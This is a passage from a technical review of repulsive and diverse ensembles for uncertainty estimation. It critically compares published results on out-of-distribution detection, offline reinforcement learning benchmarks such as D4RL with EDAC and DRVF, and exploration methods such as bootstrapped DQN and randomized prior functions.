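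The method starts from one trained classifier with frozen weights. Ten linear output layers, or heads, replace the last layer and share the frozen network's features. Each training step fits the heads on a batch of labelled images and pushes their predictions apart on a separate batch, which needs no labels.

The table shows how well the heads detected four sets of unfamiliar images after training on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. TinyImageNet contains photographs of objects, Places365 contains photographs of scenes, Texture contains surface patterns, and SVHN contains house numbers. All scores are again detection probabilities.

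| Images used for repulsion | TinyImageNet | Places365 | Texture | SVHN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.788 | 0.856 | 0.859 | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100 training images | 0.571 | 0.577 | 0.515 | 0.458 | 80.6% |
| Training images with shuffled patches | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.902 | 0.861 | 80.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.904 | 0.943 | 80.5% |
| Texture | 0.793 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.962 | 80.3% |

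Repulsion on the training images ruined the detection of unfamiliar images. The score of 0.458 on house numbers is worse than guessing, which means the heads disagreed more about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

If two linear heads differ by a weight vector δ, their outputs for an image with features ψ differ by δ·ψ. Suppose familiar images have features (1, 0) and unfamiliar ones have (0.3, 0.9). Repulsion on familiar images separates the heads along (1, 0). With δ = (1, 0), they differ by 1 on familiar images but by only 0.3 on unfamiliar ones. Repulsion on unfamiliar images can instead produce δ = (0, 1), so that the heads agree on familiar images and differ by 0.9 on unfamiliar ones.

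This reversal did not appear in the whole networks that D'Angelo and Fortuin trained, although their repulsion also used training images. One possible reason is that the networks' features could change during training, whereas the heads' features were fixed.

Repulsion on TinyImageNet gave better detection than five separate networks on all four sets, scoring 0.943 against 0.823 on house numbers. The five networks were more accurate, at 83.3%. TinyImageNet photographs also give the heads rough examples of unfamiliar images, and the benefit depends on those examples being representative. Repulsion on textures improved detection of textures and house numbers but worsened it on the two sets of photographs.

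Steger and colleagues suggest shuffling patches of the training images when no outside images are available, since this destroys the shapes that identify an object. The results mostly support the idea on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, where one shuffled version lowered detection of house numbers from 0.926 to 0.779 and also did worse than no repulsion on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, Places365 and Texture images. The paper's claim that shuffling achieves "similar quality" to outside data is therefore too general.

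Another of their tests measures whether an ensemble can distinguish uncertainty caused by missing data from uncertainty caused by randomness. The training set mixes clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, and the unfamiliar images are clothing and characters from other scripts. The heads of an ideal ensemble would agree that an ambiguous digit is ambiguous and disagree only about the unfamiliar images. Without repulsion, ten heads separated the two groups with a score of 0.962. Repulsion between the heads' weights left the score unchanged, while function-space repulsion on images from a related set of handwritten characters raised it to 0.995.

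This improvement did not lead to better decisions in an active learning test, where the classifier starts with 20 labelled images and repeatedly receives labels for the five it is most uncertain about. Heads reached similar accuracy with and without repulsion, and so did separate networks.

Value learning has an advantage over image classification here, because an offline agent can generate unseen actions and compute which actions its policy would choose. Steger and colleagues warn that repulsion will not help if the inputs where it is applied don't cover those the model meets in use. Applying it at the policy's own actions is a natural way to cover them. Their result on training images also fits An and colleagues' finding that a variance bonus failed when applied at recorded actions.

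### Why diversity hurts large classifiers

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2024), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, made the broadest case against encouraging disagreement. They trained 574 ensembles of small and large classifiers with four penalties on the members' predictions that could each encourage or discourage diversity, and also ran tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Encouraging diversity could help ensembles of small networks, but it made ensembles of large networks worse, and these could improve when diversity was discouraged.

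Abe and colleagues attribute this to the confidence of large classifiers, which usually give nearly all the probability to one class. Suppose ten members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. None of them can go much higher, so they can only disagree substantially if some move towards a wrong class. If one member drops to 0.01, the average falls to 0.892 and the ensemble's loss, −log p, rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

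Small classifiers tend to be less confident, so the probability they give the correct class can move up or down. If ten ensemble members each give it a probability of 0.6, one can move to 0.7 and another to 0.5 without changing the average. Members can then make different errors that cancel, as in the ambiguity decomposition for regression.

A Q-value is a regression output and, unlike a probability, isn't capped at 1. The explanation therefore doesn't carry over to Q-ensembles, and Abe and colleagues say that large regression ensembles can benefit from diversity. However, errors cancel when predictions are averaged, and many Q-ensembles take the minimum instead.

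The study also does not test repulsion between weights, features or slopes, which most of the methods described so far use. Steger and colleagues take earlier work by the same group as evidence against diversity on training data in particular. They kept accuracy almost unchanged by applying repulsion away from the training data, although freezing the features also limited how much accuracy they could lose.

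Abe and colleagues recommend building ensembles from stronger members, even if those members are less diverse. Their earlier paper, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), questioned whether an ensemble's uncertainty estimates offer anything that a single larger classifier cannot. Replacing the ensemble with a single larger network is harder for value functions, because a Q-network has no class probabilities to indicate its confidence.

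### Tests on value functions

The right uncertainty can be calculated exactly in small decision problems. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it has succeeded in three of four trials. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives its Q-value a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 1.8. With 30 successes in 40 trials, the mean is 7.4 and the standard deviation is 0.67.

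An ensemble that fits the average outcome exactly would estimate 7.5 in both cases, with no spread. The spread bonus in the earlier one-point calculation would give the same spread in both cases, so neither method would reflect the additional 36 trials.

*Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) found a similar fault in problems with a finite number of states. An ensemble-style estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell to a small value however little data there was, even with 25 observations of a problem with 80 possible transitions. The estimate was for a learned transition model rather than Q-values, and it reflected variation from training instead of missing data.

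For neural value functions, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, ran a more direct test. They collected data with a partly trained policy on a simulated task, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright, and trained networks to estimate that policy's values. They labelled a fixed set of states as familiar or unfamiliar according to how often the policy visited similar ones. They then made three checks:

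- whether the spread was higher in unfamiliar states, using the same detection score as the image tests
- whether the spread was correlated with the actual error in the value estimate
- whether the estimated value of the starting state matched the reward from simulated episodes.

The networks get their spread from randomised priors instead of a repulsive term. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random function g. Training makes the trainable part cancel g where there are data, and the differences that remain elsewhere give the ensemble its spread. In a regression test with clusters of data, an ordinary ensemble of ten networks lost its uncertainty between clusters, as did an ensemble that used untrained networks for g. Those untrained networks were almost straight lines, so a trainable part that cancels one at two clusters also cancels it in between. With random functions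 that varied over short distances, the ensemble kept its uncertainty, which grew with distance from the data.

Bootstrapping then caused a problem that does not arise in regression. With a fixed g added to every estimate, the trainable part learns as if the reward were r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a). If r = 1, γ = 0.99, g(s, a) = 2 and g(s′, a′) = −1, that reward is −1.99 instead of 1. These false rewards differ between ensemble members, and their effects carry back to earlier states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore trained separate networks to estimate the mean value, cancel g, and carry the leftover uncertainty back. The separate networks improved both uncertainty measures at every smoothness of g they tried, and kept the value estimate closer to the simulated reward.

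Neither uncertainty measure reflects the overall scale of the spread. Comparing the spread with that of an exact posterior would test its scale, but an exact posterior can be computed only for small problems.

A literature search that included 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested a repulsive term on value functions against an exact posterior or known value errors. The closest result is from An and colleagues, who compared the spread for random and recorded actions, but they used one dataset and checked only which spread was larger. Testing a repulsive ensemble on the pole-swinging task would go further and take little extra work, because that test already has labelled states and reference values.

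## Benchmark results from fixed datasets

In offline benchmarks, researchers train an agent on a fixed dataset, then run it in a simulator and measure the reward it collects. Repulsive methods score well with far fewer networks than plain ensembles sometimes need. However, plain ensembles usually reach similar scores once they have enough networks, so repulsion may help mainly by making the agent more cautious.

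### D4RL and its score

D4RL is a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Most of the results below come from three of its simulated robots: halfcheetah, which runs, hopper, which has one leg, and walker2d, which has two. An and colleagues used six datasets for each robot, from different sources:

- random: a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random
- medium: a partly trained policy with about a third of the expert's performance
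- expert: a fully trained policy
- medium-expert: a mixture of data from the medium and expert policies
- medium-replay: the experience of an agent that trained up to medium level
- full-replay: the experience of an agent that trained up to expert level.

A dataset's full name combines the robot and the source, as in hopper-medium. Most of the datasets contain a million steps.

The robots earn rewards on different scales, so D4RL normalises the score:

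score = 100 × (reward − random policy's reward) / (expert's reward − random policy's reward).

A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. For example, if a random policy has a return of 20 and an expert has a return of 3,220, a policy with a return of 1,620 scores 50. Scores can be negative, and they can exceed 100 because the expert is not optimal.

### EDAC and the plain ensemble

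The ensemble-diversified actor critic (EDAC) pushes apart the slopes of its members' Q-values at recorded actions. An and colleagues compared it with a plain ensemble with the same shared minimum target but no repulsive term. The other baselines were behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of unseen actions without measuring uncertainty. The scores are averages over the 18 datasets, with four random seeds for each.

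| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 49.9 |
| CQL | 73.7 |
| Plain ensemble, 2 networks | 16.2 |
| Plain ensemble, 10 to 500 networks | 84.5 |
| EDAC, 10 to 50 networks | 85.2 |

Adding networks raised the plain ensemble's score by 68 points without any repulsion. EDAC scored only 0.7 points higher than the larger plain ensemble and beat it on 10 of the 18 datasets. Its whole advantage came from walker2d, where it led by 3.1 points on average, while on the other two robots it was about half a point behind. An overall lead of 0.7 points is weak evidence of better policies. On halfcheetah-random, the two scores differed by 0.4 even though the algorithms were identical, because An and colleagues set EDAC's penalty to zero there.

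The clearer benefit is that EDAC needs fewer networks. For the reported scores on hopper, the plain ensemble used 200 to 500 networks and EDAC used 50, although An and colleagues say that fewer than 50 are enough. The reported sizes exaggerate the saving on some datasets, because An and colleagues tried to keep the settings consistent for each robot even though the plain ensemble already did well on the replay datasets with five networks or fewer.

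EDAC cuts training time by less than it cuts the number of networks, because a graphics processor can run the networks in parallel. On hopper-medium, 1,000 training updates took 44.1 seconds with 500 plain networks and 30.8 seconds with EDAC. Memory use fell from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes.

EDAC had its largest lead over the plain ensemble on a much smaller dataset. In pen-human, a simulated hand learns to handle a pen from 25 human demonstrations, about 5,000 steps in total. EDAC scored 52.1 and the plain ensemble scored 9.5, below the 25.8 from copying the demonstrations. An and colleagues tried plain ensembles of up to 200 networks, while EDAC used 20. It is less clear that EDAC beat CQL on this task, since CQL scored 35.2 in An and colleagues' runs but 55.8 in its original paper.

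### How the score depends on the strength of repulsion

An and colleagues also varied EDAC's coefficient η on the six hopper datasets, with 50 networks throughout.

| Hopper dataset | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| medium | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 94.5 | 75.5 |
| expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.9 |
| medium-expert | 46.9 | 103.8 | 110.7 | 109.8 | 109.8 |
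| medium-replay | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 20.6 |
| full-replay | 105.6 | 104.9 | 105.4 | 104.0 | 106.3 |

On the medium and expert datasets, the ensemble fails without repulsion, but even the weakest repulsion setting brings it to expert level. Each of these datasets comes from a single policy, so it contains little evidence about what happens when the agent acts differently. The replay datasets contain actions from many stages of training, and the ensemble does well on them without repulsion. Too much repulsion can severely hurt performance, however, and on medium-replay the score falls to 20.6.

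On hopper-random, every increase in η lowers the score. An and colleagues explain that the penalty makes the policy favour recorded actions, which lowers the score when those actions are poor. By this account, η controls how cautious the policy is, and its best value depends on the quality of the data.

The choice of η also affects the comparison with the plain ensemble. An and colleagues set it to 0 on hopper-random and 1 on the other hopper datasets. If they had used 1 on hopper-random too, the score there would have been 6.7, and EDAC's average over the 18 datasets would have been 84.1, slightly below the plain ensemble's. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not choose η by comparing scores, because scoring the candidate policies requires running them.

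### DRVF with and without its bonus

DRVF, the method of Yu and colleagues, rewards spread in the value estimates at the policy's own actions. Using two to five networks, each with a Bayesian last layer, it averaged 83.9 over 15 datasets. On the same datasets, Yu and colleagues list 82.5 for the plain ensemble and 82.9 for EDAC. DRVF's average isn't comparable with EDAC's 85.2 because it excludes the full-replay datasets.

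Yu and colleagues also reran EDAC's published code with five random seeds, which provides an independent check of the original scores. The new score was within 1.5 points of the original on 14 of the 15 datasets. On hopper-random, EDAC scored 12.6 instead of 25.3. The rerun scores average 82.1, and the listed 82.9 matches the average of the original scores.

Yu and colleagues then removed the bonus from DRVF, first with the same small number of networks and then with a larger ensemble.

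| Dataset | 3 to 5 networks, no bonus | 3 to 5 networks, with bonus | 10 to 50 networks, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 70.0 | 69.2 | 68.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 59.0 | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 86.6 | 104.2 | 105.6 |
| walker2d-medium | 2.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 47.6 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 0.5 | 112.4 | 113.7 |
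| hopper-medium | 1.7 | 102.0 | 100.9 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 85.1 | 102.9 | 102.9 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 5.0 | 112.3 | 111.4 |
| Average | 39.7 | 95.7 | 95.1 |

On four of the nine datasets, an agent with few networks learns only with the bonus. On walker2d-medium-replay, the standard deviation without the bonus was 48.2, about as large as the mean, so some runs must have succeeded while others failed. On halfcheetah-medium, the bonus made no difference. Yu and colleagues report no separate tuning for the runs without the bonus, so part of the performance gap could come from settings that suit only the full method.

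The larger ensembles reached almost the same scores without the bonus. This supports the claim that repulsion reduces the number of networks needed, but not that it gives the agent information that more networks couldn't. The Bayesian last layers may also contribute, because 50 networks with them scored 100.9 on hopper-medium, while 50 plain networks scored 7.3 in the EDAC experiments. DRVF takes its minimum over several samples from each network. If it drew ten from each, 50 networks would supply 500 Q-values, as many as the plain ensemble used on that dataset.

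DRVF has far fewer parameters than the ensembles it is compared with, but it does not always train faster. On hopper-medium it has 1.5 million parameters, compared with 13.7 million for EDAC and 135.8 million for 500 plain networks. A training epoch took 33.1 seconds with DRVF, 25.5 with EDAC and 117.1 with the plain ensemble. These times were measured on a different processor from the one An and colleagues used. On halfcheetah-medium, where the plain ensemble needs only ten networks, an epoch took 33.4 seconds with DRVF and 19.4 with the plain ensemble.

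Yu and colleagues also added the bonus to PBRL, an earlier ensemble method with its own penalties for uncertainty, and tested it with three to five networks on the same nine datasets. On hopper-medium, the only dataset where PBRL was failing, the score rose from 25.2 to 102.2. On the other eight, the changes ranged from −6.4 to +5.6 and averaged 0.1.

### Repulsion at random actions

DRVF's performance depends on which actions receive the repulsion bonus. When Yu and colleagues applied it to random actions instead of the policy's actions, the score on halfcheetah-medium fell from 69.2 to 0.5, whereas removing the bonus altogether gave 70.0. Across the nine datasets, the average score was 15.0 with the bonus on random actions and 39.7 without any bonus. Only hopper-medium-replay kept a good score with the bonus on random actions, at 80.9.

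Yu and colleagues report that the random-action bonus inflated the Q-values on halfcheetah and walker2d until they diverged. A likely reason is that few random actions lie close to the recorded ones, so the Bellman error does little to limit the spread at random actions, and the growing spread can carry over to actions the policy considers.

This result also casts doubt on a common test of uncertainty. An and colleagues used random actions to represent unseen ones when they compared spreads. A bonus at random actions widens the spread at those actions, so it should do very well on that comparison, but the agents still failed. A test of uncertainty for offline agents should therefore include unseen actions that the policy might choose.

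### Mazes

D4RL also includes AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal. The robot receives a reward only at the goal and has to combine parts of different recorded routes. Yu and colleagues compared DRVF with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids the problem of unseen actions by never using their values in training.

| AntMaze dataset | DRVF | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| umaze | 94.2 | 88.6 |
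| umaze-diverse | 59.4 | 63.6 |
| medium-diverse | 56.2 | 73.0 |
| medium-play | 65.2 | 74.0 |
| Average | 68.8 | 74.8 |

DRVF did better only on the simplest maze dataset. It needed ten networks on the other three, and Yu and colleagues switched to independent targets for these tasks. They could not get EDAC's published code to work on AntMaze, so the comparison does not test whether spreading slopes would do better. It shows that an agent with no uncertainty estimate can do well if it stays with actions that the data cover.

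### Tuning, and a plot of the uncertainty

Yu and colleagues adjusted five settings for each dataset: the strength of the bonus, the number of networks, the weight on the Bellman error, the weight decay, and whether to use layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale. They used 13 different combinations for the 15 robot datasets. Weight decay and layer normalisation can themselves stabilise Q-values, so DRVF's one-point lead over the plain ensemble may be due as much to tuning as to its treatment of uncertainty.

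Their direct evidence on uncertainty is a contour plot. They trained DRVF on medium-replay data, which contain no expert episodes, and treated data from the expert policy as unfamiliar. They then projected the states and actions onto two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together, and coloured the plane by estimated uncertainty. The expert data lie mostly in areas of high uncertainty for DRVF, but not for PBRL.

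The plot is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for repulsion. It gives no detection score, and t-SNE can distort distances, so it is hard to tell how well the uncertainty separates the two kinds of data. It also doesn't compare the spread with the actual errors in the Q-values. Above all, DRVF and PBRL differ in much more than the bonus, so a plot of DRVF without the bonus would have been a better comparison.

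### Better uncertainty or stronger caution?

Repulsion could raise scores without improving the uncertainty estimates. If a repulsive term doubles every spread in an ensemble of ten networks, the expected minimum drops from 1.56 to 3.1 original spreads below the mean. This is about as low as the expected minimum of 500 plain networks, but the ranking of actions by uncertainty stays the same.

Hopper-medium fits this explanation well. On this dataset, 50 plain networks scored 7.3 and 500 scored 100.3. Adding networks of the same kind mainly lowers the minimum estimate, from about 2.25 to 3.03 standard deviations below the mean, without widening the spread. A repulsive term would only have to widen the spread of 50 networks by 35% to have the same effect, so EDAC's score of 102.2 does not require better uncertainty estimates. The larger DRVF ensembles did as well without the bonus, which also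 supports this explanation.

Some of An and colleagues' results are harder to explain by caution alone. On hopper-random, increasing the number of plain networks from 50 to 500 raised the score from 25.3 to 31.3, so the extra caution did no harm. Adding the weakest repulsion to 50 networks also lowers the minimum, but it reduced the score to 9.3. Stronger caution could still explain the drop if repulsion widened the spread by much more than 35%, but An and colleagues do not report the spreads for these runs.

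Increasing the number of networks in CQL from 2 to 100 lowered its score on hopper-medium from 61.9 to 43.7, as expected if CQL was already cautious enough. Adding EDAC's penalty instead of more networks raised the score to 69.2. If the penalty only added caution, it should have lowered the score. However, results varied by 6 to 9 points between runs, so the increase may be due to chance.

An and colleagues' test of a variance bonus on walker2d-expert rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that any added spread helps. At its highest strength, the bonus produced more spread than EDAC, but the agent earned a raw reward of only 368, compared with 5,236 for EDAC, and its average Q-value was −929, compared with 392. It clearly matters where the spread grows. However, the bonus also penalised the recorded actions heavily, so it was probably far too cautious and not a fair comparison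 with EDAC.

Repulsion might improve results by making the agent more cautious or by changing the pattern of the ensemble's spread. Comparing repulsive and plain ensembles at equal caution would separate these explanations. Both ensembles would have the same number of networks and use a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean. Researchers would tune this multiple for the plain ensemble as thoroughly as they tune the repulsion coefficient, then compare agents with the same average penalty at the policy's actions. If the plain ensemble did as well, repulsion would be a way of adding caution, but if the repulsive ensemble still did better, the pattern of its spread would be the likely reason.

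The converse test would keep the repulsive term but scale down all the spreads so that their average matches the plain ensemble's. If the benefit disappeared, it must have come from the size of the penalty. The same experiment could also check whether the spread predicts the actual errors, because a simulator can estimate the correct Q-value of any action by taking it and then running the policy, many times over.

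Neither An and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report such a comparison. An and colleagues did tune the number of plain networks, but varying the multiple this way takes a lot of compute and covers only a small range. Even with 1,000 networks, the most they tried on hopper, the expected minimum is only 3.2 spreads below the mean, less than the 4 or 8 that Ghasemipour and colleagues mostly subtracted.

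### A rival that uses the same disagreement differently

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work with plain ensembles and change how the agent uses the members' disagreement instead of increasing it. They object that taking the minimum over members separately for each action ignores how the members' estimates for different actions are related.

Suppose one member values two actions at 10 and 4, another values them at 4 and 10, and the policy chooses each action half the time. Both members value the policy at 7, but the plain ensemble values it at 4 because it takes the minimum for each action, which is 4.

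Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minimums with a set of plausible value lists, each giving a value to every action in the state. The agent assumes the worst list in the set for its current policy. One version allows any weighted average of the members' lists, which gives 7 in the example. Another fits an ellipsoid around the lists, based on their mean and how the values vary together. The ellipsoid can cover 90% of the members, so a single extreme network doesn't determine the result. The plain ensemble is the special case in which the set is a box, with a separate range for each action.

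The method needs a finite list of actions, so Chenreddy and Delage did not test it on D4RL's robot tasks. They built a benchmark in which they control the size of each dataset and the risk tolerance of the policy that collects it, since a policy that avoids risks rarely takes some actions. The table shows results for RiverSwim, a problem with a handful of states, and for two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Scores of 0 and 100 again correspond to a random policy and a good reference policy.

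| Task | Dataset size | Plain ensemble | Weighted averages | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 10 steps per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim | 1,000 steps per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole | 1,000 steps | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| CartPole | 100,000 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 steps | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 steps | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The ellipsoid helped most when data were scarce. On LunarLander, it raised the score from 69 to 97 without a repulsive term. A version that uses an epinet instead of an ensemble did equally well there. An epinet is a network that takes a random vector as an extra input and gives a different value function for each vector.

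Collapse is still possible with this approach. Chenreddy and Delage note that their training loss can be minimised when all the sampled value functions are identical, which would shrink the set to a point. They suggest preventing this with early stopping, a prior or a constraint that keeps the distribution spread out. A repulsive term could serve the same purpose. It is compatible with their approach because it affects how much the members disagree, while their approach affects how the agent uses that disagreement.

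Chenreddy and Delage say that diversity improved uncertainty estimation in earlier experiments, and they adapt EDAC's penalty to discrete actions by comparing differences between Q-values instead of slopes. But they report no score for EDAC on these three tasks, so their results don't show whether repulsion would have closed the gap. Small datasets would be a good test, because EDAC scored much higher than the plain ensemble on pen-human, which has 5,000 steps.

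## Experiments with agents that collect their own data

An agent that collects its own data can use the spread to seek out uncertain actions instead of avoiding them. If the ensemble collapses and every member undervalues an untried action, the agent may never take that action and so never discover the error. The standard exploration methods get their spread without repulsion, so they are the baseline a repulsive term needs to improve on.

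### Exploration over many steps

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes a corridor of seven states in which the agent starts in the middle and has three steps. The left end gives a small known reward, the right end gives an unknown reward, and the other states give none. The agent can learn about the right end only by going right three times in a row, and the first two of those steps bring neither reward nor information. Osband and colleagues call planning for information several steps away deep exploration.

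Many agents explore with ε-greedy, a rule that takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action otherwise. This rarely works in a long corridor. If the agent has to go right 20 times and chooses by coin flip, it succeeds about once in a million episodes.

An ensemble with plenty of spread can fail in the same way. Suppose four of ten members favour going right at all 20 steps and the other six always favour left.

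| How the agent uses the ensemble | Chance of reaching the right end |
|---|---|
| Follows one random member for the whole episode | 40% |
| Draws a new member at every step | about 1 in 91 million |
| Takes a majority vote at every step | 0 |

The spread in each state is the same in all three cases, but the agent succeeds only if the same ensemble members are optimistic in one state after another and it keeps following one of them. Most of the tests described so far measure the spread one state at a time, so they cannot show whether an ensemble is good for exploration.

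### Bootstrapped DQN

DQN is a standard method that trains a Q-network for tasks with a finite list of actions. Osband, Blundell and colleagues developed bootstrapped DQN, which gives the network several output heads, each of which is an ensemble member. The agent picks a head at random at the start of each episode and uses it to choose actions until the episode ends. Each head trains on its own Bellman targets, so a high value estimate for a distant state raises that head's estimates for the states leading to it, back to the start.

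The test used corridors of increasing length N, with 2,000 episodes for each method. The other agents had the same network architecture, but one drew a new head at every step, one took a majority vote and one used ε-greedy. Only bootstrapped DQN performed well in long corridors. An agent without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which exceeds 2,000 once N reaches 22.

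Even if no head has learned the whole route, one head that overestimates the value of the next untried step can draw the agent towards it, because that head's targets pass the overestimate back to earlier steps. This helps an agent that collects its own data, but the same error would mislead an offline agent.

The heads differ mainly because they start from different random weights. Osband, Blundell and colleagues also tried training each head on a random part of the data, but this made little difference on Atari games, so they gave every head all the data. They suggest that separate targets can enlarge small initial differences, and warn that random starting weights will not be enough for every problem. *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2021) found that exploration depends heavily on the starting weights of the Q-networks and hardly at all on those of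 the policy networks.

Theory for a linear version of the method suggests that it works if the heads are at least as spread out as the correct posterior. Too much spread wastes episodes, but too little can stop the agent from ever finding the reward. A repulsive term that spreads the heads too widely is therefore more acceptable for an exploring agent than for an offline one.

On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% sooner than DQN on average, with roughly similar peak performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, it reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from doing so. These comparisons are now dated because they use a version of DQN from 2015.

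### Random prior functions

An ensemble trained only on zero rewards may predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited, which gives the agent no reason to go there. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) adds a fixed random prior function to each ensemble member, so that some members predict positive values in unvisited states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also added such functions in their 2026 pole-swinging test.

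For linear models with normal noise, this method produces exact posterior samples. Suppose a single weight gives an action's value, and both the prior and the noise have variance 1. Each member draws a prior value w̃, adds its own random noise to each of the n observations and fits the result with a penalty on changes from w̃. Its estimate is

(w̃ + sum of the noisy observations) / (n + 1).

The variance between members is (1 + n)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which is the posterior variance. The spread is 1 with no data and 0.1 with 99 observations, as for actions A and B under the exact posterior. Unlike a spread bonus, the method needs no repulsion coefficient, but it still requires a choice of prior. The added noise is necessary because without it the spread after 99 observations would be 0.01.

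Osband and colleagues also explain why each member needs its own target. Suppose a random estimate X trains on an independently drawn target Y. The expected squared error is

(mean of X − mean of Y)² + variance of X + variance of Y.

This is lowest when X has no variance, so uncertainty about the next state does not propagate to the state before it. The prior term in DRVF would keep some spread in X, but that spread would not come from uncertainty in Y.

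In their main experiment, the agent falls through a grid of N rows and moves left or right at each step. Only one route leads to a reward, each step along it subtracts a small amount from the agent's total, and the action that moves the agent right varies from state to state. They compared three ensembles of 20 networks on grids of up to 60 rows. The first had no prior, the second had a penalty that pulled each network's weights towards their random starting values, and the third had prior functions added to its networks.

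All three did much better than ε-greedy, but only the ensemble with prior functions solved the large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, so doubling N from 30 to 60 multiplied that time by about 8. The same doubling multiplies the learning time of random exploration by about a billion.

The weight penalty failed, much as weight-space repulsion failed in the regression tests where function-space repulsion worked. Osband and colleagues suggest that in large networks a penalty on the weights gives little control over the Q-values.

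On a version of the pole-swinging task that penalises every movement of the cart, the ensemble with prior functions was the only method that earned any positive reward.

### Unequal weight norms in online learning

Sheikh and Bölöni tested their penalties, which make the networks' weight norms unequal, on three simple games, Catcher, PixelCopter and Asterix. They trained ensembles of two to four networks on a shared target based on either the lowest or the average Q-value. The agents act ε-greedily on this combined estimate, so the spread of the networks' Q-values does not direct their exploration. The experiments test whether repulsion helps an online agent learn accurate values.

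With the best penalty for each game and algorithm, the return at least doubled on PixelCopter and rose by at least 50% on Asterix. On Catcher, the agents with a penalty reached the best possible performance after about 2 million steps and stayed there. The unpenalised agent that used the lowest Q-value needed 3.5 million steps to reach its peak and then declined.

Sheikh and Bölöni compare the five penalties by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a result lies above the average for the same setting. Averaging their scores over the 18 combinations of game, algorithm and ensemble size gives:

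| Penalty | Average z-score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.86 |
| Theil index | 0.44 |
| Atkinson index | 0.40 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 |
| MeanVector | 0.35 |
| Variance of logarithms | 0.33 |

The improvement is consistent, but z-scores do not measure its size. If five methods always tied and the sixth was always worse, the sixth would score −2.24 and the others 0.45, however small the gap.

The penalties hardly differ, which suggests that their effect comes from something they share. They all lengthen some weight vectors and shorten others, so a comparison with ordinary weight decay would help show whether diversity is responsible. Tuning may also explain part of the gain, because Sheikh and Bölöni chose the best of four penalty strengths, while the plain ensembles mostly kept published settings.

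#### Whether similarity tracks return

Their direct evidence that collapse lowers returns comes from one Catcher run with two networks. The networks were less similar at episodes 500 and 2,000, when returns were relatively high, and very similar at episodes 1,000 and 3,000, when returns were lowest. Four measurements from one run are weak evidence, and they don't show which change caused the other.

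The similarity index, called centred kernel alignment, is also a poor measure of spread. For two networks with one output each, its linear version is the squared correlation between their outputs over a set of inputs. If one network outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three inputs and the other outputs 11, 12 and 13, their similarity is 100%, although the spread is 5 for every input. The fall from 96% to 90% similarity that Sheikh and Bölöni report is therefore weak evidence about the spread.

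They also started every network from the same random seed. The plain ensembles did about as well as before on Catcher and PixelCopter, so differences in starting weights seem to have contributed little there. In bootstrapped DQN, by contrast, such differences supply most of the diversity. Shared targets may explain why the results differ.

When started from identical weights, several of the agents with a penalty learned slowly at first but still reached the best performance. The slow start is expected, since the penalties do not push networks with equal norms apart until their separate training batches make them differ.

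#### MED-RL and an attempt to repeat it

Sheikh and colleagues later tested MED-RL, their set of such penalties, on six simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. They report significant improvements, in some cases of more than 300%, though a percentage that large can also reflect a very low baseline.

Sheikh, Frisbee and Phielipp (2022), in *DNS*, then added the Gini penalty to REDQ, an algorithm with ten Q-networks that share a target. Their results did not match those published for MED-RL. They attribute this to differences including the learning rates and the use of ten random seeds instead of five. Hassam Sheikh is the first author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause. The benefit of the penalty probably depends on the training settings.

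### Choosing which networks to train

The DNS paper also reports that REDQ's ten Q-networks collapsed in nearly every run on three robot tasks. They gave almost identical values after about fifteen training steps and still did at the end of training.

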